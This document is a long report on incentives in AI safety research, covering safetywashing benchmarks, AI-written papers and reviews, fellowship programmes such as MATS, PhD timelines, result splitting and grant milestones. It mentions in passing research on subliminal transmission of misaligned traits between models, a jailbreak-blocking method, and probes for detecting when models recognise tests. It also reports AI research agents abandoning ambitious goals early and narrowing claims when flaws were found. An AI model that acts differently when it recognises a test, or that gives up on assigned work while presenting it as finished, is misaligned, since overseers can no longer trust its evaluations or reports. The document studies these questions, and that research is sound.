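When reviewers want a measurable gain, safety researchers need a benchmark to show it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether gains on such benchmarks reflect progress in safety. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Using principal component analysis, they combined each model's scores into one number, its position on the scale that accounts for most of the variation between models. Then they checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number.

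"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer can raise the score on such a benchmark by building a generally more capable model and then present the gain as safety work, which is the practice the title refers to. Other benchmarks, including some tests of bias, showed little relation to capability. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can separate empirically from general capability gains, and report how strongly a new benchmark correlates with capability.

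Reviewers could therefore ask a team that claims a safety gain to show that its model improved by more than would be expected from its general ability. This would strengthen the test without changing the research question.

The correlation has limits as a filter. A more capable model may really be safer in some respects, since knowing more facts helps it avoid falsehoods. A safety property can also correlate with capability in today's models but not in later ones, and a researcher worried about that change would still want to measure it. A low correlation also does not make a benchmark valid. Google DeepMind's example of a detector that catches only openly planned lies would fail whatever its correlation with capability. If reviewers come to treat a low correlation as proof of relevance, researchers may pick the safety problems that are easiest to separate from capability.

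### When papers become cheap

AI agents can now do much of the work that used to fill the months before a deadline. Raffel reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026) that a coding agent can produce a plausible workshop submission from a few earlier papers and an outline of the research process after a few hours of computing.

The effect of agents on problem choice depends on which projects they speed up most. In the earlier example, the hard project takes three years and the easy one eight weeks, so an evaluator who counts results would have to value one hard result as much as 19.5 easy ones to make up for the difference in time. If agents cut the hard project to two years and the easy one to one week, the hard result would have to be worth 104 easy ones. If agents shortened both by the same proportion, the ratio would stay at 19.5, but more hard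 projects would fit between two deadlines. A team could also use the saved time to test more models or run a control it would otherwise have cut.

Some of the best evidence from a field close to AI safety comes from a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. The workshop's chairs counted 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026 (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*). The share with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Over the same period, the share from people who were first author on several submissions rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. In both groups of papers, a detector classed more text as AI-written than in the average submission.

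Those papers did not generally do well. More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while the rejected papers had the most flagged text. The detector measures only writing style, so a paper written by a human may still report experiments that an agent ran. But the result suggests that expert judges were not rewarding volume itself, which would reduce the incentive to produce it.

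Reviewers may not stay that reliable. By 2026 the detector classed 17% of the workshop's reviews as entirely AI-written. Arditi and colleagues found 24 AI-written papers that had at least one such review and at least one that was not, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI. If the pattern holds more widely, low-effort papers will get some of their approval from low-effort reviews, and a careful paper on a hard question will stand out less.

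Much of the growth may come from newcomers. If so, it is weak evidence of whether experienced researchers have switched to easier problems. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author enlisted as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest had about half the acceptance rate of other papers. But the organisers report that many established researchers also feel pressure to use AI to publish more, as jobs become harder to get.

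*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by ICML organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes authors who submit many papers with small variations on one theme, a habit that generative AI has made worse. ICML now treats an author's other submissions as prior work, so authors have to show what each paper adds to the rest. This makes repeating an easy project less rewarding, but an author can still comply by choosing several easy projects on unrelated themes.

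## Ten-week AI safety fellowships and how their projects are chosen

Many newcomers do their first AI safety research during a fellowship, usually on a question a mentor proposed. MATS ran its largest programme so far in summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. After the main ten to twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who did.

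### Length, output and extensions

Most other programmes are similar. ERA, based in Cambridge, runs for ten weeks and Pivotal for nine. SPAR lasts three months, but participants work remotely for only five to 20 hours a week, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship. Astra, in Berkeley, is longer, running from September 2026 to February 2027 according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

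| Programme | Main phase | Expected output | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | A symposium talk, and in the largest track a paper, tool, set of tests or report | 6–12 months |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | A submitted paper | None advertised |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | A presentation, and usually a paper or preprint | Optional continuation |
| ERA | 10 weeks | A research project | Funded posts of 6 months or more for top fellows |
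| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Usually a paper or policy brief | Up to 6 months, with about 90% accepted in one recent cohort |
| Astra | Up to 6 months | A research project | None advertised for this cohort |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | A public output such as a paper | Possible |

The programmes differ more in working hours than in length. A MATS fellow works 400 to 480 hours in the main phase, while a SPAR participant working ten hours a week does about 130, or little more than three full-time weeks. SPAR reports that many participants and mentors keep working together after the three months, so some of its papers probably took longer than the programme.

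Some programmes have moved away from the ten-week format. According to Constellation, an earlier Astra cohort worked from January to March, with an extension to June. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, announced in April (OpenAI, 2026), lasts almost 21 weeks.

Extensions change a fellow's prospects much more than a few extra weeks in the main phase. In the earlier example of a problem that takes three years on average, a fellow has a 6% chance of solving it in ten weeks, and a twelve-month extension would raise that to about 33%. But fellows choose their projects before they know whether they will get an extension. The acceptance rates also leave out any fellows who did not apply because they felt they had too little to show.

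### From a list of projects to a symposium talk

MATS divides its fellows into streams, each built around the research agenda of one or more mentors. In the Anthropic stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic and other organisations pitch projects at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out and look for obstacles before they state their preferences. In the second week they start on an assigned project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes their main mentor.

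Other mentors narrow the choice further. One mentor listed by MATS, from Google DeepMind, proposes about five projects that they consider important and tractable, to help fellows succeed. The mentor of another stream offers a fixed list, warns applicants not to expect to work on their own ideas, and divides the twelve weeks into fast sprints with regular deadlines and milestones. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, assigns projects by default but is open to pitches. At SPAR, people choose even earlier, when they apply. According to the program, applicants for spring 2026 picked from more than 130 listed projects.

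Theoretical streams leave the choice of project more open. One stream, on agent foundations, studies the conditions under which people could justifiably trust an AI system. Its mentor and fellows discuss topics of shared interest, but they still aim to settle on one by the second week.

During the project, fellows typically meet their mentor for an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows submit a research plan midway and present their work at the end. MATS scopes projects in the empirical track, its largest, to produce something concrete by the end of the program.

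The deadline therefore affects many projects before a fellow has seen them, because a mentor who needs five projects that fit into twelve weeks will leave out the ones that do not. An investigator could measure this effect by comparing the projects mentors offer to fellows with those they give to permanent colleagues. If mentors offered fellows much narrower questions, that would suggest that the short schedule had led them to favour easier problems from the start.

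Having mentors choose projects can also keep work going on a question too hard for one fellowship. A mentor with a permanent post can split a five-year problem into parts, give one to each cohort and track how the parts fit together. Most newcomers could not do this alone. But a fellow who takes a project from a list gets little practice in choosing one. LASR Labs tells applicants that the choice of question is often the most important research decision, and that learning to judge which projects are promising often takes many years. Its fellows spend one week of thirteen on that choice. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows at GovAI, which works on AI governance, spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing their own topic.

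### Does the research plan prevent substitution?

In the summer 2024 version of its *Research Plan*, MATS asked fellows for two to five pages, which it expected to take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe a threat model (a plausible way that advanced AI could cause serious harm) and a theory of change (how the project might reduce that risk). They also had to cover the main ways the project could fail, the planned experiments and outputs, and possible later work.

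MATS designed the plan to resemble an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which at the time paid for many extensions. Fellows who wanted to stay on would reuse much of the plan in their grant proposals. Of the plan's 100 points, 20 were for the threat model and 40 for the theory of change, including whether the fellow had stated the key assumptions. The other 40 were for activities and outputs that were specific, achievable in the time available and tied to a schedule.

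The theory of change gives some protection against problem substitution. In the earlier ten-week example, the fellow would have to write down the assumption that when models recognise a test, they act on that recognition. A mentor could then question the assumption while the fellow still had time to address it.

But fellows write the plan weeks after most of them have settled on a project, when it is easier to look for a threat model that suits the project than to change the project. The plan is also partly practice at persuasion. MATS told fellows they should learn to explain the importance of their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders, and a persuasive fellow can find a theory of change for almost any experiment.

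The scoring favours short projects too. A fellow whose question would take three years to answer could score well on importance and still lose many of the 40 points for outputs. MATS reduced this effect by asking how the schedule would change if the planned work failed. It also gave the mentor's assessment more weight than the plan when deciding who could continue.

Fellows also write the plan too early for it to show whether they later overstate their results. MATS could ask them to state in the final paper which of the plan's assumptions they had tested. This would take more time out of a short programme, and one early participant complained in a MATS alumni survey that the proposal and a five-minute talk had already taken "quite a bit of time away from research".

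### Who goes on to publish

The most detailed public figures on fellows' papers come from an analysis of MATS's selection process dated 10 May 2026 (MATS, 2026). It has no named author, but MATS or someone working for it evidently produced it, since it uses internal records and recommends changes for the next intake. One part, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, counts the fellows in each cohort who had published at least once after the programme.

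The cohorts have labels such as 6.0 and 6.1. The .1 labels mean extension phases, since MATS used "5.1" for the extension that followed its winter 2023–24 programme. The analysis counts each fellow once, under their latest cohort, so the .0 groups should leave out everyone who went on to an extension.

| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
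| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | No separate figures | 14% |

Fellows who took an extension published more often than those who didn't in every cohort that has separate figures for the two groups. In cohort 6, they published a median of three papers each, compared with one for the other fellows. But MATS selected which fellows got extensions. For the 2024 extension, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan, and MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants.

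Even slight selection could account for the gap. In cohort 6, 57 of 75 fellows published. If MATS had chosen the 33 extension fellows at random and the extension had made no difference, about 25 of them would have published. In fact, 31 did, so MATS would have needed to pick only six more future authors than a random draw would have. In cohort 8, it would have needed to pick two or three more.

The extra months probably helped as well. In surveys and interviews about the 2024 extension, fellows generally told MATS that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that others could easily judge. These fellows had chosen to stay, but their accounts fit the figures.

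Fellows in the extension still faced deadlines after the ten-week program ended. Papers for NeurIPS and for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability were due in May, and MATS reported that such dates shaped what fellows concentrated on. It considered adding project milestones to match these deadlines.

Comparisons between cohorts are harder because later cohorts have had less time to publish. MATS notes that fellows in cohort 6 had had about two years, and those in cohort 9 about six months. Publication rates can change quickly in that time. In an alumni survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, a third of the 18 respondents from the cohort 8 extension had published, compared with 63% of the whole group in the May 2026 count. The samples differ, but the low figure for cohort 9 is not evidence that its fellows chose worse projects.

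These numbers don't measure whether fellows worked on proxy problems. A fellow who settled a minor question counts as published, while one who spent the fellowship finding out why the usual methods fail on a major question may not. In the 2024 extension, a third of fellows fell short of their original goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them. MATS did not report whether those who fell short had changed their question or run out of time.

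### What became of some fellowship projects

A project that looks small at the end of a fellowship may grow later. Anthropic describes a fellow who developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Given a handful of example attacks, the method blocks the whole class they belong to. This is easier than making a model immune to every attack in advance, but it works only if the developer notices the first few. Anthropic still made the method a key component of the safeguards on models it released under its stricter ASL-3 safety standard.

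In another project, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, working with two Anthropic mentors, helped produce open-source tools that partly trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Researchers outside Anthropic can now use them to trace supported models and to test their guesses by changing a model's internal features and watching the output. The tools let the fellows contribute to explaining models in general without having to finish that work in four months.

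Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated. In their simplest case, a model with a preference for owls generated number sequences, and a model trained on those sequences developed the same preference. The owl experiment was a proxy for a more worrying possibility, that misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The team found that it did, even after they carefully filtered the data, but they found the effect only when the two models shared a base model. The project was well scoped because the team tested whether the proxy result carried over to misalignment and reported the effect's limits.

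Anthropic chose to advertise these examples, so they do not show how often fellows' work leads to further work. Over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published something from their fellowship, but projects that fellows dropped are much harder to trace. Some follow-up is also unplanned. At MATS, a group of new fellows began extending the research of an earlier fellow to whom nobody had introduced them. Programmes that want to spread a long problem over several cohorts would need to keep better track of earlier fellows' work.

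### The missing comparison group

In 2026, a specialist in impact evaluation audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including six of the seven compared above, and found that none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who had not taken part. Only two had reported the response rate for the survey they used to support their claims about outcomes.

In reply, MATS pointed to its 2024 alumni survey, which was answered by 72 people, 46% of those who had taken part in its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But people cannot easily judge what they would have done otherwise, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were determined to enter the field anyway.

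For programmes that score applicants and admit those above a cut-off, the auditor proposed comparing the people just above it with those just below. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect the programme. The auditor suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety after 18 months and who had published. MATS objected to randomising admissions because weaker fellows could waste its best mentors' time when there may be only a few years left to prepare for very capable AI. The cut-off study avoids that problem because it uses admission decisions that programmes have already made.

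MATS's admissions process makes the design harder to apply. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and a composite score decided which 600 or so in the empirical track reached the final stage. The cut-off was clear, but MATS found that streams almost never picked people from the bottom of the 600. Applicants just above the cut-off were therefore hardly more likely to become fellows than those just below it, so comparing them would reveal very little.

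The final decisions allow a better comparison, between the lowest-ranked people admitted to each stream and the highest-ranked people on its waiting list. Each stream ranked its own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. The order near the cutoff seems to be partly luck, because application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. But a study with 63 people on each side would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 25 percentage points in an outcome such as the share who publish. Several programmes would have to pool their data to find a smaller effect.

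Data on jobs and publications would also not show how fellowships affect the choice of problems. To measure that, experts would have to rate how ambitious both groups' later projects were, without knowing who had been a fellow. The same comparison between accepted and rejected applicants for extensions would be more informative, because everyone would have completed the main phase and the main difference would be the extra time. MATS turned down 14 people for its 2024 extension, too few for a firm answer from one round.

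### What ten weeks buys when agents do the engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a research project an AI agent can carry out. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

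The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found fundamental flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the design. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

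The agents' behaviour resembles what critics fear from fellows, but the agents had no careers to protect. They had a deadline, but a shortage of time does not explain why they stopped exploring so early. Kirgis and colleagues had set a minimum period for exploration, which another agent could waive, and it did not solve the problem. Poor judgement about when an idea has had a fair test can therefore lead to a retreat to an easier question, and inexperienced people may make the same mistake. A longer fellowship would help them only if they used the extra time to test ideas properly.

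The study covers two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

A fellow can now fit about ten runs of that length into ten weeks. Anthropic and Astra each offer fellows around $15,000 a month for computing, which would cover the model budget for five runs a month. A fellow could use the agents to finish three easy papers, or could have them try several approaches to a hard question, work out which failures came from a bad idea and which from a weak test, and still have weeks left for the most promising approach.

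Programmes influence that choice through the people they admit and the work they praise. MATS used a standard coding test, CodeSignal, in earlier admissions. In three cohorts, the scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Mentors rated only people who were admitted, most of whom could presumably code well, but MATS's analysis still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. For its empirical track, MATS still looks for fellows whose main tool is machine learning engineering, though it also wants them to have enough research taste to know which experiments are worth running.

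## PhD timelines, publication counts and the splitting of results

A PhD gives a researcher years to work on a problem, compared with weeks in a fellowship. The median time to a US doctorate in computing is 5.7 years from entering the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from starting any graduate study, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Most statistics PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, which offers a joint degree with machine learning, finish in four or five years. The University of Edinburgh's *Applicant FAQs* list the length of its PhD in machine learning systems as strictly four years, though students can take an unfunded fifth year to write up.

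### When the papers count

Most PhD students have their papers judged before they finish the degree, and this can begin before they start it. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan advise people who take a job first to ask whether it will let them publish and get a strong recommendation letter. Students then apply for internships and fellowships partway through the PhD, with only their finished work to show. The final part of the degree matters for hiring, and Edinburgh tells applicants that it offers many opportunities to build a profile through conferences and publications.

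A student working on the three-year problem from the earlier example would probably solve it within a five-year PhD, but has only a 39% chance of solving it in time to apply for an internship 18 months in. If the internship matters enough, the student effectively has 18 months to produce a result, not five years.

Evaluators may also differ in which publications they count. *Beyond Journals* (2026) reports that computer scientists in Hungary have to choose early between journal papers, which help them earn a PhD and win grants at home, and papers at top-ranked conferences, preferably as first author, which they need for a career abroad.

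There seems to be no public count of papers per machine learning PhD student, or per new hire, for 2025 or 2026. The closest figure from AI safety is a median of three papers among MATS's cohort 6 extension fellows, who are a selected group. In biology, PhD students and postdocs at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory averaged 3.6 articles each, according to *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*. Machine learning students have to guess how many papers are enough, and cautious students will choose a high number.

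### The least publishable unit

Researchers can publish more papers by dividing the same work into smaller pieces, a practice often called salami slicing. The least publishable unit is the smallest piece of a result that can stand as a separate paper. *The publishing game* (Broad, 1981), a news article in *Science*, discussed the practice. According to the summary in *Evaluation by Citation*, the article reported that papers were getting shorter, author lists were getting longer, and researchers preferred four short papers to one long one.

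Broad worried that publication lists had become less informative to employers, writing that "hard numbers on a curriculum vitae no longer necessarily add up to hard work". In *Publish and perish*, Van Der Weyden retells Broad's example of James Watson, whom Harvard promoted to associate professor based on 18 publications, including the one on the structure of DNA, whereas most later candidates would need at least 50.

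### One finding, three papers

In this hypothetical case, a PhD student wants to know whether models that behave well in tests keep behaving well afterwards. The student writes 2,000 pairs of tasks, each with one version that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. The student uses the pairs to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model has recognised a test. The probe works on one model and, after some adjustment, on another, but it fails on tasks that take the model hours. The student has not yet checked whether models behave differently when the probe detects recognition.

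A single paper could report all of this, including the missing check, after about 16 months. The student could also send a smaller paper to each of the next three conferences.

| Paper | What it reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The probe detects recognition in one model | The failure on long tasks |
| Dataset | The 2,000 pairs, with scores for several existing detectors | Whether the test versions differ in some irrelevant way, such as more formal wording |
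| Second model | The probe also works on another model | Whether either model acts on the recognition |

The failure on long tasks doesn't fit easily into any of the three papers. It would give reviewers a reason to reject the method paper, it would be off topic in the dataset paper, and by the last paper the student has moved on. The student has even less incentive to run the check on behaviour. It would take about four months and might show that recognition doesn't affect what the models do, which would make the three published papers much less important. Trying the probe on a third model would take less time and would almost certainly produce a fourth paper.

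Problem substitution can happen even if none of the three papers contains a false statement. It happens when the student, or someone citing the papers, presents them as evidence that developers can now catch models that behave well only in tests. Readers may also take the papers for three independent confirmations, although they all depend on the same 2,000 pairs. If the probe has only learned to detect formal wording, all three papers are wrong.

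Something similar has happened in medicine. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes a trial with three groups of patients that its investigators published as two stand-alone trials. Each paper compared a different treatment with the same third group, and neither cited the other. A reviewer who combined the two would count the third group twice.

Splitting can also help readers. If the student released the dataset separately, other teams could use the task pairs a year earlier and might find the problem with the wording themselves. Astronomers interviewed for *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021) approved of splitting results when it helped the community respond to and build on them, but disapproved when the pieces were immature. The Association for Psychological Science's *A ‘Bite-Size’ Rebuttal* defends short papers, arguing that they force authors to report only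 the experiments that matter. Short papers may well reduce padding, but an author under pressure may decide that a failed experiment does not matter.

Reviewers could make it safer to include a negative result. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers favour a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results over a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately. A reviewer who followed this advice would count the failure on long tasks in the student's favour.

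### How often researchers split their results

In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, about 8% of respondents admitted to splitting results, and more than 35% considered it unproblematic or only somewhat problematic, even though the question specified that it came at the expense of scientific quality. In *Misconduct, Marginality and Editorial Practices in Management, Business and Economics Journals*, 51.7% of the editors who responded to a survey had come across it. The 8% figure is probably too low, because people underreport their own bad habits. The editors' figure is weak evidence of how common splitting is, because an editor who has handled hundreds of papers is counted after seeing just one case.

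Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) disagreed about how often researchers split results across papers. Some said it happens rarely, others that it happens all the time. Splitting is hard to judge partly because an outsider cannot easily tell where one result ends and the next begins.

In some cases, researchers have clearly split their results. A contributor to Physics Today (1993) knew of at least 11 papers that the same authors had drawn from one data set over seven years, where one or two would have been enough. A PhD student interviewed in *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* said his supervisor wanted a result split between him and a master's student so that each could be first author and the master's student could apply for a fellowship. This is direct evidence that career timelines can lead researchers to split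 a result, although it comes from one interview in another field.

Counting such cases at scale is harder. In *Is there such a thing as "Least Publishable Unit"?*, Budd and Stewart (2015) looked at researchers with US government funding who had published in two leading medical journals, and found that each had several other papers from the same grant. But one grant can pay for several distinct studies, so the count does not distinguish researchers who split their results from those who did more work.

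*Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* uses a stricter test, counting two papers as a split only if they report different outcomes from the same sample. That test would miss the invented student's last paper, because it studies a new model. A better test for alignment papers would be whether the main claim of one paper depends on an experiment that its authors postponed.

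### What publication records show

If splitting results had become more common, each researcher should be publishing more papers. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) tested this with 41,427 researchers who published their first papers between 1900 and 1998. The study counted each person's papers over their first 15 years of publishing. It included only authors with three or more initials, to avoid confusing people who share a name.

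Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per person had risen in recent decades, but the number of co-authors had risen faster. When they divided each person's papers by their average number of co-authors, output had not increased overall and had mostly declined. Counting only first-author papers gave a similar result. They concluded that the common belief that researchers split their results into many trivial papers is probably wrong or at least exaggerated, and that researchers had responded to pressure, if at all, mainly by collaborating more.

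Christian Leibel extended the work to recent careers in *More Papers, Not More Output*, which covers people at Western institutions who began publishing in 1996 or later. Between the cohorts of the late 1990s and those of the early 2010s, papers per person in the first ten years rose by 22% to 46%, depending on the field, and authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. Output adjusted for co-authorship changed by −9% to +8%, and the only increase disappeared under other reasonable methods.

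Leibel's adjustment gives more credit to the people who probably did more of the work. On a paper with three authors, the first gets 61% of the credit, the middle one 11% and the last 28%. The invented student, working with two co-authors, would get 0.61 for leading one long paper and 1.83 for leading three short ones. Even if the three rotated positions across the short papers, the student would get 1.0. Splitting therefore raises adjusted output, so a large increase in splitting should have been visible in the adjusted figures unless something else offset it.

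Each paper may now take more work. Cordero, de León-Rodriguez and colleagues (2016), in *Life Science’s Average Publishable Unit (APU) Has Increased*, examined 1,464 articles from ten biology journals and found that the average number of figures and tables rose from seven in 1993 to 14 in 2013. Almost all the growth was in supplementary material. Papers at the small end grew too, which is the opposite of what Broad described. If authors now have to put more into every paper, they could be splitting their results more and still publish no faster. Fanelli and Larivière answer that people who complain of fragmented science would then have to believe that papers are becoming both fewer and poorer.

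These studies are good evidence against a general rise in splitting, but they leave the situation in AI safety fairly uncertain. Leibel did not include computer science, and Fanelli and Larivière's youngest researchers started in 1998, long before the current growth in machine learning conferences. Both studies measure change, so they would not detect a habit that was already common in the 1990s and stayed common. They also focus on people who kept publishing for ten or 15 years, and so mostly omit those who left because a hard problem had given them nothing to publish. Shorter periods showed an even clearer decline in adjusted output, however, so including some of the people who left does not support the claim that splitting has increased. The studies also don't distinguish a student who writes three complete papers on easy questions from one who writes three on hard questions.

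Larger teams may give researchers another reason to split results into more papers. Later cohorts at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory had as many papers per person as earlier ones, but fewer as first author. If an employer wants first-author papers and five people have worked on a project, the four who aren't first author have a reason to ask for another paper.

### Advice for and against an alignment PhD

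In a post with Ortega and McGowan that mainly reflects his own opinions, Adam Gleave says a PhD should be the default for people who want to develop and lead their own research agenda. A student gets almost guaranteed funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off supervisor, can work on nearly any topic. Gleave thinks that is long enough to try two or more ambitious, risky agendas. A PhD is also much longer than a MATS extension or the projects the UK AI Security Institute recommended to its applicants.

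Gleave also warns that many students waste this freedom on "safe, incremental work", and that a PhD does little to teach them whether a result matters for safety. He recommends starting with other people's ideas and moving to one's own after a year or two. With the numbers from the earlier example, a student who spent two years on other people's ideas would have a 49% chance of solving the three-year problem in the remaining two years of a four-year programme, and about a 71% chance in the remaining 3.7 years of a 5.7-year one.

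*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a technical AI safety PhD in Germany, is more doubtful about the freedom. Some professors hire students for a specific project they have a grant for, and others reject ideas they dislike. In the author's experience, academics often ask whether an idea would make a publishable and popular paper before they consider its effect on the world. The author accepts, though, that a PhD lets people have ideas, watch them fail and gradually learn to judge them, which is hard in a job where a manager chooses the problem.

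The two posts disagree most about feedback. Gleave writes that an experienced supervisor can often tell within a week that an idea is a dead end, when testing it could take six months. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes weekly meetings with supervisors who may not know the student's area, and projects that run for months before anyone can say whether they worked. The two accounts plausibly describe different research groups. Under Gleave's post, one commenter objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and reward obscure writing. Someone replied that some groups do put publishing above everything, but that even an ordinary PhD trains people to include a baseline, repeat their runs and report confidence intervals, which AI safety researchers without that training often fail to do.

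The length of a PhD is also a drawback. Gleave estimates that learning to lead research takes about five years, which makes the degree a poor choice for someone who expects transformative AI within that time and a much better one for someone who expects it in ten. Applicants also have to wait to start. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, which recommends a PhD over independent research for many people leaving programmes like MATS, said in late 2024 that applicants could not begin until about September 2025.

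Before starting the PhD, the author who left had planned to reconsider partway through, and found that this made it easier to quit. Both that author and Gleave advise applicants to talk to a supervisor's current students. An applicant who hopes to work on a hard problem could ask those students what happened to the last person in the group who spent a year on something that failed.

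## Milestones and renewals in AI safety grants

A researcher who leaves a fellowship or finishes a PhD often needs a grant to keep working on the same question. The length of the grant matters, as do the funder's checks along the way and the conditions for getting more money. The table compares the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI and with EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund high-risk research.

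| Programme | Size | Length | Checks | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1 million | 6–24 months recommended, or 4–6 if AISI paid directly | Milestone reports before monthly payments | On request, not guaranteed |
| Safeguarded AI, machine learning, Phase 1 | Up to five teams | 3.5 months | A full proposal for Phase 2 | Open competition for Phase 2 |
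| Safeguarded AI, machine learning, Phase 2 (cancelled) | One award of £18 million | About two years | Agreed technical milestones and quarterly reports | Team had to plan for other funders |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |

The three-year maximum in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call is longer than any length in the table.

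The Long-Term Future Fund, predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, averaging about $42,000 each. In one call, quoted in *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, the fund invited people to spend a few months on an open alignment problem and produce "a few blog posts or videos". In early 2025 it could not support work beyond 31 August, according to its application page as quoted by a commenter on *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*. The fund could therefore support a project starting in March for six months at most, whatever its research question.

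AISI publishes more detailed conditions in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Staff review each final report to check whether the grantee has met all the agreed outcomes. If a grantee cannot finish, the funders hold a formal review and may end the grant or ask for part of the money back, unless the grantee has valid reasons. AISI does not say whether discovering that an idea fails is a valid reason. According to AISI's *Grants*, its smaller Challenge Fund also pays monthly in arrears after milestone reports.

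Funders can reject a vague research question at the application stage, before any milestone is due. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to meet all five selection criteria, including feasibility and "actionability", which meant clear, tangible outputs. Originality was another criterion, so safe repeats of earlier work should have been rejected too. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 people or teams applied, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners include economists working on a theory of how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, so these criteria do not exclude theoretical work.

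Shortlisted applicants spent several weeks refining their proposals with an expert from AISI, so the institute should have an early and a late version of many proposals. An investigator could compare them to see whether the questions became narrower.

### Results and decisions

A result milestone is an output the researcher promises to deliver by a set date, such as a working detector or a proved theorem. A decision milestone is a choice, such as whether to continue with an approach, that someone has to make by a set date using criteria agreed beforehand. If the approach fails, the researcher misses a result milestone but can still meet a decision milestone by showing why the work should stop.

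The length of a grant can greatly affect a researcher's chance of answering a question. Suppose a researcher has several independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. It takes three months to find out whether an approach will work, and nine more to finish one that does. A one-year grant leaves time to test and finish only one approach, so the chance of an answer is 20%. A two-year grant leaves time to test up to five and still finish the last one, which raises the chance to 67%.

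Two consecutive one-year grants would work as well if the funder renewed the grants of researchers who reported dead ends. If renewal required a finished result, four out of five researchers would lose their funding after the first year, and the chance of an answer would stay at 20%. A researcher who expected this would have good reason to choose an easier question.

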